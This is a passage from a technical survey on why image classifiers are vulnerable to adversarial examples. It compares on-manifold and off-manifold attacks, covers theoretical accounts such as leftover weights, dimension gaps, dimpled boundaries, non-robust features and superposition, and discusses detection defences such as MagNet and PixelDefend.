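The theorem also applies to human vision, since a person is a classifier too. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very long codes, small changes would alter people's answers for most images. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small changes, the true generator must have short codes or not be smooth, for example because it uses a separate function for each class. The result also holds approximately if G only approximates the distribution of images. If images have to move by an average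 distance of D to turn one distribution into the other, the bound on the average distance to a differently labelled image increases by D.

The same inequality qualifies the claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. Suppose a generator produces one class and a classifier gets 1% of its images wrong. At least half of all codes then lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises this limit only to 3.09, which is still small compared with 10, the typical length of a code of 100 numbers. Fewer errors help, but a very small error rate can still leave an error near most images.

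Fawzi and colleagues also measured the smallest change that alters an image's label, using images from GANs with 100-number codes. Each length in the table is a percentage of the typical length of an image, and a quarter of the images had a label-changing alteration no longer than the length listed.

| Images and classifier | Staying in the range | Going anywhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
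| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3 |
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

Changes that stay in the range had to be two to thirty times longer than changes that were free to leave it. An attacker who wants the smallest change will therefore leave the range, which fits Stutz and colleagues' measurements. The theorem's upper limits on robustness were much higher, at 36% for house numbers and 10% for CIFAR-10, so these classifiers were far more fragile than the theorem requires.

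The two columns are also connected if a classifier first projects its input onto the range. A change in any direction must then be at least half as long as the shortest label-changing one within the range to alter the label. To see why, let x be an image in the range, x′ its altered version and p the projection of x′. Since p is the closest point in the range to x′, it is no further from x′ than x is. The distance from x to p is therefore at most twice the distance from x to x′. The bound requires an exact projection, which, as we have seen, a search may not find.

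### Adversarial examples that a classifier makes "likely"

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. A classifier computes a score sₖ for each class k, and softmax turns these into probabilities. One can also use the scores to define a density over images:

E(x) = −log(exp s₁ + exp s₂ + … + exp s_K),  p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

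E(x) is the energy of x, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Low energy means high density. Beadini and Masi attacked ordinarily trained networks with PGD and found that adversarial examples had much lower energy than natural images, so they were more probable under the density implicit in the classifier. Stronger attacks reduced the energy further.

The usual training loss explains this. For an image with true label y, it equals

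loss = −s_y − E(x)

so an attack can increase the loss either by lowering the score of the true class or by lowering the energy. Suppose a clean image has scores of 10 for the true class and 0 for another, which gives an energy of about −10. If an attack changes the scores to 5 and 30, the energy falls to about −30, and the density becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times higher.

An image can have low energy and still lie far from the manifold, because ordinary training never fits this density to the data. It fits the class probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score of one image leaves its class probabilities unchanged but multiplies its density by e¹⁰⁰. Training therefore does not specifically favor a density that is high on the manifold and low elsewhere.

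The energy also depends on what the attack tries to do. A follow-up by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, compared several attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Untargeted PGD lowered the energy, as before. Targeted PGD, which aims for a chosen wrong label, raised it above that of natural images, because minimising the loss for the chosen label pushes the energy up. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares scores directly, left it about the same. Mirza and colleagues stress that adversarial examples are "more likely" only under the model, and accept that they lie off the data manifold. Beadini and Masi added a term to PGD that kept the energy near its natural level, and the attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

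Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) describes adversarial examples as having high energy, but this is the joint energy −s_y, which rises when the score of the true class falls. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), however, says they have high E(x), the opposite of what Beadini and Masi found for untargeted PGD. A density trained on images can also behave differently from one implicit in a classifier. Xiao and colleagues cite PixelDefend, a defence whose generative model gave adversarial examples low probability.

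### Is the risk off the manifold negligible?

If natural images almost never occur off the manifold, one might conclude that mistakes there hardly matter. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, use this idea in a proof. Their method trains classifiers on datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. While it generates adversarial examples for training, it subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective:

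loss − λ × (squared distance from the class manifold)

The manifold here is a set of feature vectors, the values that the classifier computes just before its last layer. A small generator for each class represents this manifold. Xian and colleagues state that the robust risk, the average loss under the worst allowed change to each image, exceeds the penalised risk by at most a constant divided by λ.

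The proof splits the robust risk into two parts, one for worst-case examples that stay near the manifold and one for those that move far from it. It bounds the second part by ρ times the largest possible loss, where ρ is the small probability that data fall far from the manifold.

This step fails when an adversary chooses the input. The robust risk is an average over clean images, and for each one the attacker picks the worst altered version. The risk therefore depends on how many clean images the attacker can push into a bad region, regardless of how often natural images occur there.

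The circle gives a counterexample. Suppose the images of one class cover the circle of radius 1, and use the pixel values as features. A classifier labels every point within 1.1 of the origin correctly and every point beyond that wrongly, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. No data fall off the circle, so ρ = 0 and the off-manifold part of the risk should be zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move every image to 1.2 from the origin. The robust risk is therefore 1, and all of it comes from off-manifold points.

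The penalised risk misses this completely. Reaching the bad region costs the attacker at least λ × 0.1², which is 10 for λ = 1,000, and gains at most 1. The best choice is to stay on the circle, so the penalised risk is 0. The claimed inequality then says that 1 is at most a constant divided by λ, which is false once λ is large enough. (The proof also adds the penalty to the loss, whereas the training objective subtracts it. With a plus sign the inequality is trivially true, but then it is about a different objective.)

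The argument would be sound if inputs were drawn from the data distribution rather than chosen by an attacker. The difference matters, because Stutz and colleagues found that classifiers with lower test error were no harder to fool with ordinary attacks. Xian and colleagues' experiments don't rely on the flawed step, because they tested their classifiers against attacks that could leave the manifold. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, their method had 55.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, compared with 52.6% for the best alternative they tried. The penalty may still help training, but that would not show that off-manifold attacks are harmless.

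### How the answer depends on the stand-in

Except on artificial data such as FONTS, every claim about the manifold is a claim about a substitute for it. Different substitutes give different answers even for the image (1.2, 0) and the circle.

| Stand-in for the circle | Distance of (1.2, 0) |
|---|---|
| The exact generator | 0.2 |
| Line through (1, 0) and one neighbour, (0.98, 0.20) | about 0.2 |
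| Plane through (1, 0) and two neighbours, (0.98, 0.20) and (0.98, −0.20) | 0 |
| The two directions in which the data vary most | 0 |
| A generator that has learned a circle of radius 1.2 | 0 |
| A normalizing flow, whose range is the whole plane | 0 |

The flat approximation works well with one neighbour, but with two, the neighbours' slight offsets from the tangent line are enough to span the whole plane, so nothing counts as off-manifold. Stutz and colleagues used 50 neighbours in 784 dimensions, which leaves many directions in which an image can be off the subspace. The imperfect generator reverses the correct result, because its range contains the altered image but is 0.2 away from the natural image (1, 0).

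The finding that ordinary attacks leave the manifold is fairly consistent across different stand-ins for the manifold. It appears with the exact generator for FONTS and with nearest neighbours, and the measurements of Fawzi and colleagues on GAN images also support it.

Claims about on-manifold adversarial examples depend more heavily on the generative model that stands in for the manifold. On FONTS, they follow from the exact generator. For handwritten digits and photographs, they require a generator that is accurate near the image and some check that the label has not changed. Song and colleagues used human judges to check the labels, but their comparison with real digits shows that their generator was not fully accurate near the images they tested. Xiao and colleagues relied on class-specific generators for the label, so some of the mistakes in their table may be the generator's rather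 than the classifier's.

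## Why are classifiers fragile off the manifold?

A classifier with only two weights can already be fragile off the manifold. Suppose the training data are two points, (1, 0) in class A and (−1, 0) in class B, so the data manifold lies along the horizontal axis. The classifier computes the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input value that the weight multiplies. Since x₂ = 0 at both training points, w₂ keeps its random starting value throughout training.

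If the final weights are (1, 5), the two points score 1 and −1, and the classifier labels both correctly. But moving (1, 0) down by 0.25 changes its score to 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, which flips its label even though the other class is 2 away. The point would have to move by more than 1 along the axis to change its label.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a small neural network. The network has m hidden units and computes

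N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x)

where the sign of N(x) decides the label. Each input has d values. The data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and ℓ is the number of directions perpendicular to this subspace. Each wᵢ starts with d independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1/d. Training changes only these weights, while each uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

As in the linear example, training never changes the part of wᵢ that is perpendicular to the data. Let x₀ be any point in the data subspace, and let k be the number of hidden units that are active there. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient of N that is perpendicular to the data has length at least

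√(kℓ / (2md))

The formula follows from writing the gradient at x₀ as the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active units. Its component in any perpendicular direction is a sum of k independent normal variables, each with variance 1/(md). The expected squared length over all ℓ perpendicular directions is therefore kℓ/(md), and the theorem guarantees at least half of that.

For example, if d = 784, the data fill 32 dimensions (so ℓ = 752), and half the units are active, the bound is 0.49. If the gradient stayed constant, a perpendicular move of about 6 would bring an output of 3 to zero. By comparison, an input whose values are all about 1 has length 28.

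A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient may change along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which constructs a perpendicular change that flips the label and has length at most

8√2 × |N(x₀)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

k′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other label. The direction of the change is the same for every input in a class and reversed for the other class.

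This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). That allows only three hidden units with 784 input values, and about 200 with the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique. The constant in the bound is also large: if a quarter of the units count towards k′ and ℓ is close to d, the bound is about 45 times the output. For an output of 3, that is longer than the 784-value input. The result is informative only for very large d, because the length of an input grows like √d while the outputs near the boundary grow much more slowly.

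If leftover starting weights cause the fragility, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, with a starting standard deviation of β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, also helps. In the linear example, shrinking the weights by 0.1% per step reduces w₂ from 5 to 0.25 in 3,000 steps, while the data keep pushing w₁ up.

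Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger changes to the input, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. Their theorems do not cover curved manifolds, which they leave as an open problem.

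### The gap between pixels and intrinsic dimension

Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image datasets by three methods.

| Images | Pixel values | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| Dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Dogs and churches, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
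| Dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

The last method compares the distances from an image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a manifold of dimension r, the second distance is typically 2^(1/r) times the first. This ratio is 1.41 for a surface (r = 2), 1.05 for r = 15 and 1.02 for r = 32. The methods disagree even on whether digits or CIFAR-10 pictures have more dimensions, but all the estimates are far below the number of pixel values.

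Haldar and colleagues prove that a larger gap allows smaller attacks. In their model, the data form clusters of intrinsic dimension r. Each cluster lies on its own flat piece, and the pieces are parallel but have different random offsets. The dimension gap g is the number of pixel values minus r. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence, a successful off-manifold change exists with an ℓ∞ norm of at most the order of

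r√(log g) / (gτ)

where τ is the typical offset per pixel value. (This leaves out factors that depend on the number of clusters and how evenly the two classes share them.) With the largest τ that their assumptions allow, this becomes √(r log g / g), so making the gap a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000, shrinks the bound about eightfold.

In the ℓ2 norm, the bound levels off instead of going to zero, so much of the ℓ∞ result comes from spreading a change of fixed length over more pixels. In the simulations, the ℓ∞ size of *on-manifold* attacks also went to zero, because a random embedding spread every intrinsic direction over all pixels. The theorem's contrast between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks in the ℓ∞ norm thus depends on how the manifold lies relative to the pixel axes.

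Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to handwritten digits to widen the gap without changing the information in the images. A border three pixels wide increases the number of pixel values from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Wider borders made the trained network easier to fool, and the ℓ2 change needed fell towards a constant, as the theory predicts. Fashion-MNIST gave similar results for ℓ∞ attacks. The border pixels are the same in every image, so they can only act as a constant term in the network, but an attacker can change them.

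They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at the three resolutions in the table. Accuracy on clean images was 99% at all three, but the networks were more fragile at higher resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found the same trend across various architectures, including ones designed for robustness.

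Extra pixels do not force a classifier to be fragile. A network that ignored the border would be exactly as robust as one trained without it. A network could also start by averaging each 5 × 5 block of a 320 × 320 image. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so this network would be as robust as one that received 64 × 64 images. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training fails to find such solutions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* found that key assumptions of the existing geometric theories failed in its experiments, which suggests that high-dimensional geometry alone may not explain the fragility.

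### Does training for longer help?

Haldar and colleagues object that the fragility in Melamed and colleagues' theorems would disappear if training continued to convergence. Under suitable conditions, the network's weights grow without limit while their overall direction converges. The final direction is a weighted sum of contributions from the training data, so it has no part perpendicular to the data. The perpendicular part of the weights remains, but it becomes negligible compared with the rest.

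The linear example shows why this is right and why it may matter little in practice. The label of (1, 0) flips after a downward move of w₁/w₂, so the classifier becomes more robust as w₁ grows. But w₁ grows only logarithmically with training time, because the usual logistic loss has almost no gradient once the labels are right. With a step size of 1, raising w₁ from 1 to 5 takes about 150 steps, reaching 10 takes about 22,000, and reaching 25 takes about 70 billion.

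In Haldar and colleagues' model, the classifier remains fragile even after training converges because the clusters have different offsets. These offsets are part of the training data, so the learned weights depend on them. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights contribute to the fragility when training is finite, but they don't accept them as the main cause.

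Their theory suggests that removing the unused dimensions should make a classifier robust. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that compressing images with principal component analysis does not do so in practice. This follow-up paper therefore proposes a different mechanism, which does depend on unfinished training. It redefines off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, rather than not at all.

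Suppose a classifier must distinguish birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak separates the rest but varies much less. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the high-variance direction, so it learns the low-variance one very slowly. In the paper's model, training time grows with the square of the ratio between the two spreads, so a direction with a hundredth of the spread takes about 10,000 times as long. Until then, the classifier may label almost everything correctly even though its boundary still runs close to the data.

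If so, long training on clean images alone should increase robustness, and the follow-up reports large gains. A network for handwritten digits, trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, reached about 80% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A CIFAR-10 network trained for 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser reached about 60% with a budget of 8/255. Adding batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations, removed the gains.

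These robustness figures need confirmation from other attacks. Very long training can make the gradient that PGD relies on so small that it rounds to zero, even if a small change to the image would flip the label. An attack that compares class scores directly, such as Carlini–Wagner, would help distinguish real robustness from a failure by PGD to find an adversarial example.

### The dimpled manifold model

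Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest how the decision boundary could end up so close to the data. In their model, the boundary runs almost parallel to the image manifold and very close to it, with shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. This differs from the usual picture, in which the boundary runs between two clusters of images.

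Training produces this shape in two phases. At first, the boundary lies at a random angle, and training pushes it towards any images on the wrong side, which brings it close to the whole manifold. A slower phase then bends it around individual groups of images, for example slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs. Because the score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes, but a small perpendicular move is also enough to change the label.

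The two phases appear in toy experiments where the data lie on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during the training of a CIFAR-10 network. The distance fell quickly over the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, although it was already small before training started.

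To measure directions on real images, they used an autoencoder as a stand-in for the manifold and approximated the autoencoder's range near each image by a flat subspace. They then found the average ℓ2 length of successful PGD attacks, both unrestricted and restricted to this subspace.

| Dataset | Any direction | On-manifold only | Ratio | Ratio expected for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
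| MNIST | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column is needed because restricting an attack to any small subspace makes it harder. If the score is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation restricted to k random dimensions out of n has to be about √(n/k) times longer than an unrestricted one. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks restricted to random subspaces and notes that specially chosen subspaces can do better.

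By this standard, only CIFAR-10 supports the claim that the gradient tends to point off the manifold. On the other two datasets, on-manifold directions were more useful to an attacker than random ones. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern across datasets when they compared the angle of unrestricted attacks with that of random noise. The attacks were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but in most cases no more so than the noise.

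The stand-in is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report that the autoencoder's version of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.88 away from the original, about 26 times the length of the attack. For ImageNet, the distance was 38.8, or 260 times the attack's length. (The paper also gives mean squared errors that imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still longer than the attacks.) The subspaces therefore describe the manifold's direction at a different image from the one under attack.

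Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model in a June 2021 video. According to its description in Let's Play Index, a video directory, he discusses an alternative "stretchy feature model" and supplies replication code. Shamir and colleagues do not mention the video in the 2022 revision of their paper. Theorems by Melamed and colleagues support the model's claim that the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is steep, but only for flat manifolds and two-layer networks.

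### How much of image space does a classifier call a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a classifier's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all images that it assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9, whether or not they are near the data. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, until the probability passes 0.9.

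They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways. One is the two-nearest-neighbour method described above. The other is the participation ratio, which uses the variances v₁, v₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

The ratio counts directions with substantial variance. For two directions, it is 2 if both variances are 1, but 1.02 if they are 1 and 0.01.

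The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the classifier and about 20 for natural images. The pattern was similar on ImageNet and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Even a prompt of random letters gave CLIP a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions.

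Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every image, and illustrate this with a toy formula. Suppose the set is a flat, filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube of possible images. The average squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a mean square of 1/6. The D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute this amount in full, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions.

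For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. The 50 comes from simulation. With the same radii, the formula gives about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 1.7, so the toy model doesn't explain attacks that small.

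They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust models. The more robust a classifier was, the lower the dimension of its sets and the further they were from random noise. Distances from natural images closely followed those from noise. For the most robust classifiers, the participation ratio fell to about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, samples that had started as noise looked like horses, dogs or deer. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

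These dimension estimates should be interpreted cautiously. If a continuous classifier gives an image a probability above 0.9 for some class, it also does so after any sufficiently small change to the image. The set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the usual sense, and the estimates measure how the samples are spread. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has full dimension, since people still recognize a cat under faint noise. Natural photographs of cats are only a small part of that set, so comparing them with the classifier's set exaggerates the difference between the classifier and human perception.

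The starting points also matter, because random noise already has variance in every direction. If a classifier is easy to fool, the search barely changes the noise before it stops, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions. A robust classifier requires larger changes, which can reduce the dimension. The correlation could therefore arise because robustness affects the measured dimension, not because high dimension causes fragility.

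High dimension doesn't always imply fragility. Suppose a classifier calls an image "bright" if its average pixel value exceeds 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. Each class fills half the cube and has a participation ratio close to 3,072. But an image with an average of 0.7 stays bright under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.2. A better test would be to reduce the dimension of a classifier's sets directly during training and see whether robustness improved.

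### Predictive features that people do not notice

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from "non-robust features", which help to predict the label but which people do not notice and small changes to the input can reverse. On this account, training rewards a classifier for using these features.

The main evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe in a two-class version. One trains a network on pictures of cats and guacamole, then slightly alters each picture so that the network gives it the other label. A second network learns only from the altered pictures and the first network's labels, so everything that looks like a cat is labeled "guacamole" and vice versa. Yet the second network labels a substantial fraction of ordinary cat pictures correctly. The visible content of its training images would have taught it the opposite labels, so the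 small alterations must have carried information that also applies to real cats.

Shamir and colleagues offer an alternative, geometric explanation. The altered cats lie just below the first network's boundary, and the altered guacamoles lie just above it. A boundary close to the original therefore also fits the new labels and classifies ordinary images correctly.

The linear example shows that this is possible, but not that training will produce it. The altered points are (1, −0.25), now labelled B, and (−1, 0.25), now labelled A. The old weights (1, 5) fit these points and also label the original points correctly. But the weights (−4, 1) fit the altered points with a much larger margin and get both original points wrong. Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (−1, 0.25) to the weights, so with enough training the classifier gets the original points wrong. The alterations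 here carry no information about the original points, because the original points never vary in the vertical direction. The experiment works on real images, which suggests that the alterations there include directions in which natural images do vary.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robust dataset", altered so that ordinary training produces a more robust classifier. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they use it to argue that no specific aspect of standard training, such as the optimiser or batch normalisation, can fully explain adversarial examples. If one did, classifiers trained on the robust dataset would also be fragile. The same argument counts against explanations based only on the number of pixels, which is the same in both datasets, but not necessarily against those based on how images vary within pixel space.

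### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as the cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Researchers often describe a network's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction. Superposition means a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly affects the readings of others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can choose many small activations whose effects add up.

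For example, suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.005 makes a change of length 0.005 × √400 = 0.1 and raises the reading of the target by 400 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.2. A change of the same length along the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 0.1. The attack also looks like noise, because the 400 features may be unrelated to each other and to the target. Errors in one layer can then help an attack on the next.

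Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the network more robust and also reduced superposition.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in them and so could not test whether it causes fragility. Instead, they took ResNet-18 classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Reconstruction should be easier when there is less superposition, and the autoencoders did reconstruct the activations of robust classifiers more accurately.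 But adversarial training may also simplify activations in other ways. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of fragility, and consider it possible that it is the main one.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations are partly compatible. An attack can move an image along unused pixel directions, and features or superposition may determine how a network responds to that change. But some observations support one explanation more than another.

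A grey border contains no information about the label, so non-robust features alone give no reason to expect that adding one makes a classifier more fragile. Haldar and colleagues' experiments therefore favour the dimension account on this point. However, the border is identical in every image, so it lacks the offsets between clusters that their theorem uses, and leftover starting weights could also produce the effect. Repeating the experiment with much smaller starting weights in the first layer would help distinguish these two causes.

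The failure of principal component analysis is evidence for the explanation based on predictive features, because removing unused dimensions should have helped if they were the whole cause. The experiment with wrong labels also supports this explanation, since weights left over from a random start contain no information about cats.

A sharper test of these explanations is whether they account for transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained independently. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, while Gorton and Lewis list it among the phenomena that superposition can explain.

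If fragility came only from leftover starting weights, an off-manifold change that fools one network should not fool another with different starting weights. For example, moving (1, 0) down by 0.25 fools the classifier with weights (1, 5), but it raises the score of one with weights (1, −5) from 1 to 2.25. With 752 directions perpendicular to the manifold, two random ones typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a change designed for one network would have only about 4% of its effect on the other. But networks with the same starting weights should share many of their adversarial examples.

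Haldar and colleagues' first model predicts transfer in both cases, because the harmful off-manifold direction depends on the offsets in the data, not the starting weights. Superposition predicts transfer only if similar features overlap in the two networks.

Non-robust features should also transfer, because different networks trained on similar data can learn the same ones. A direction in which natural images never vary can't help predict their labels, so these features must lie in directions with at least a little natural variation. An autoencoder with a short code may leave out those directions, and an attack along them may then look off-manifold only because the autoencoder approximates the manifold too coarsely.

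Ordinary attacks transfer between networks and are mostly off-manifold, but this does not show that the off-manifold part causes the transfer. Shamir and colleagues found that the on-manifold part produced only 2% to 8% of the effect on the network under attack. That part could still produce most of the effect on a second network if the off-manifold part had little effect there.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a way to measure how many of the directions that fool one network also fool another. If a network's score is roughly linear, one can choose q perpendicular directions that each change the score 1/√q as much as an equal step along the gradient. If the allowed change is five times the smallest one that fools the first network, up to 25 perpendicular directions can therefore fool it, and one can count how many also fool the second.

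Combining this count with a known manifold, such as the one defined by the exact generator for FONTS, would separate the on-manifold and off-manifold parts. An experiment could restrict the attack to directions exactly perpendicular to the manifold, then test the resulting changes on networks with the same starting weights and on networks with different ones. If the changes transferred only between networks with the same starting weights, that would support Melamed and colleagues' explanation. If they transferred equally well to the others, the cause would have to be something the networks share, such as their training data or architecture.

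## Can off-manifold adversarial examples be detected?

If ordinary attacks push images off the manifold, a defender could try to detect the images that lie off it. A detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score is above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of natural images it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random natural image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

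### Distance from the range

The most direct test uses the projection onto a generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues search for the code z* whose image comes closest to the input x, and report an attack if

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

where θ is the threshold. They tried this on handwritten digits and on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. For each test image, they compared the score of the original with that of a version altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The attacker could not see inside the classifier, so the changes came from a substitute network trained to imitate it.

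The test worked well when the search used many steps and, especially, many restarts. If the search gets stuck on a natural image, it overestimates the image's distance from the model's range and causes a false alarm. Adversarial examples with small ε were hard to detect without many false alarms.

More search steps improved detection, even though a long search starts to reproduce the adversarial change, which lowers the attacked image's score. The extra steps presumably lower the scores of natural images by more.

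The largest ε in these experiments was 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is a very strong change, and Samangouei and colleagues note that even people struggle to classify some of the altered clothing. A rough calculation shows why smaller changes are harder to detect. The VAE of Bora and colleagues missed real digits by a root mean square of about 0.07 per pixel. If an attack's change is perpendicular to that error, the squares add up:

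| Adversarial change per pixel | Squared distance per pixel | Compared with a clean digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0049 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.0085 | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0949 | 19 times |

A change of 0.06, about the size of Szegedy and colleagues' attacks on digits, less than doubles the score. Some natural digits probably score that high.

The threshold therefore has to lie above the distances of natural images and below the smallest change that fools the classifier, which may not be possible. The linear classifier with weights (1, 5) mislabels the point (1, 0) once it moves more than 0.2 away from the data line. Rejecting everything more than 0.1 from the line would protect the classifier, if natural images stay within 0.1. But if noise or a poor generator puts many natural images at 0.25, any threshold that accepts them also accepts adversarial examples. An adversarial example inside the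 generator's range passes at every threshold, because its distance is zero.

### Autoencoder error

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, had already proposed a test that needs no search. They trained an autoencoder only on natural images and used its reconstruction error to estimate an input's distance from the manifold. For changes too small to affect this error much, they added a second detector that runs both the input and its reconstruction through the classifier and compares the resulting class probabilities. These should shift if the autoencoder removes an adversarial change, but stay roughly the same for a natural image.

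The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q are from their average m:

½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ)

One of MagNet's detectors uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare a classifier's output probabilities for an image with those for the image's autoencoder reconstruction. For two classes, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) gives a divergence of about 0.01, and a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.37. Meng and Chen found this detector more sensitive than reconstruction error to powerful attacks.

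MagNet also sends the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the input. Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 99% for nine of ten attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack with full knowledge of the defence, accuracy was zero. Meng and Chen expected this, because a classifier combined with a defence is itself a classifier, and an imperfect classifier still has adversarial examples. They proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each use. Accuracy was then 80% against an attacker who knew everything except which autoencoder was in use.

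### Probability under a generative model

Distance from the range is useless for a model that can produce every image, but one can test the image's probability instead. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. They computed the model's probability for the input x and for all N training images, and then ranked x among them:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than x) / (N + 1)

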